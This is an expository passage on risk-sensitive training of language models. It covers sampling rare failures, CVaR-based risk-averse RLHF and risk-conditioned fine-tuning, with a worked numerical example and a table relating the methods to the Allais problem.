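Ordinary training can miss rare failures because they seldom come up. If a model fails on 1% of attempts and the algorithm draws eight outputs for a prompt, there is a 92% chance that none of them will be a failure. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) describes a method that generates more low-reward outputs so that the model can learn to avoid them. This method addresses a sampling problem, which someone who maximizes expected utility has good reason to want solved.

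Other methods change the objective. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) builds on Risk-Averse RLHF, an earlier method that maximizes the average reward of the worst outputs for each prompt. Economists call this average the conditional value at risk, or CVaR. A number α sets the share of outputs that count, so 0.05 means the worst 5%. The earlier method needs a new model for every value of α. Liu, Wu and colleagues train one model that accepts α as a setting, so a user can ask for more caution in medical advice than in creative writing. In their tests, this model performed nearly as well as models trained separately for each value.

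Applying CVaR to each prompt separately gives a higher score to a model that concentrates its failures on a few prompts than to one that fails equally often but spreads its failures across all of them. Suppose good answers are worth 80 and failed ones 0, and α is 0.05. A model that fails 1% of the time on every prompt has a CVaR of 64 for each. If a model always fails on one prompt in 100 and never on the others, its average CVaR is 79.2. Like the system that failed only on poems, the second model suits a user who can avoid the prompts it fails on, but not one who needs them answered.

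CVaR is not linear in the output distribution, so it might seem to solve the Allais problem. In the hospital example it doesn't, whatever the value of α:

| α | Shared 89% good | Shared 89% failed |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.89 | Steady system ranks first | Tie |
| Between 0.89 and 0.94 | Steady system ranks first | Steady system ranks first |
| Exactly 0.94 | Tie | Tie |
| Above 0.94 | Uneven system ranks first | Uneven system ranks first |

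No row produces the hospital's preferred switch from the steady system to the uneven one. The earlier mix of the overall average and the average of the worst 5% does produce it, but a developer would have to know the hospital's preferences before training for them. In risk-conditioned training, the developer or user picks α according to how much caution the task seems to need, rather than estimating it from people's choices between systems.
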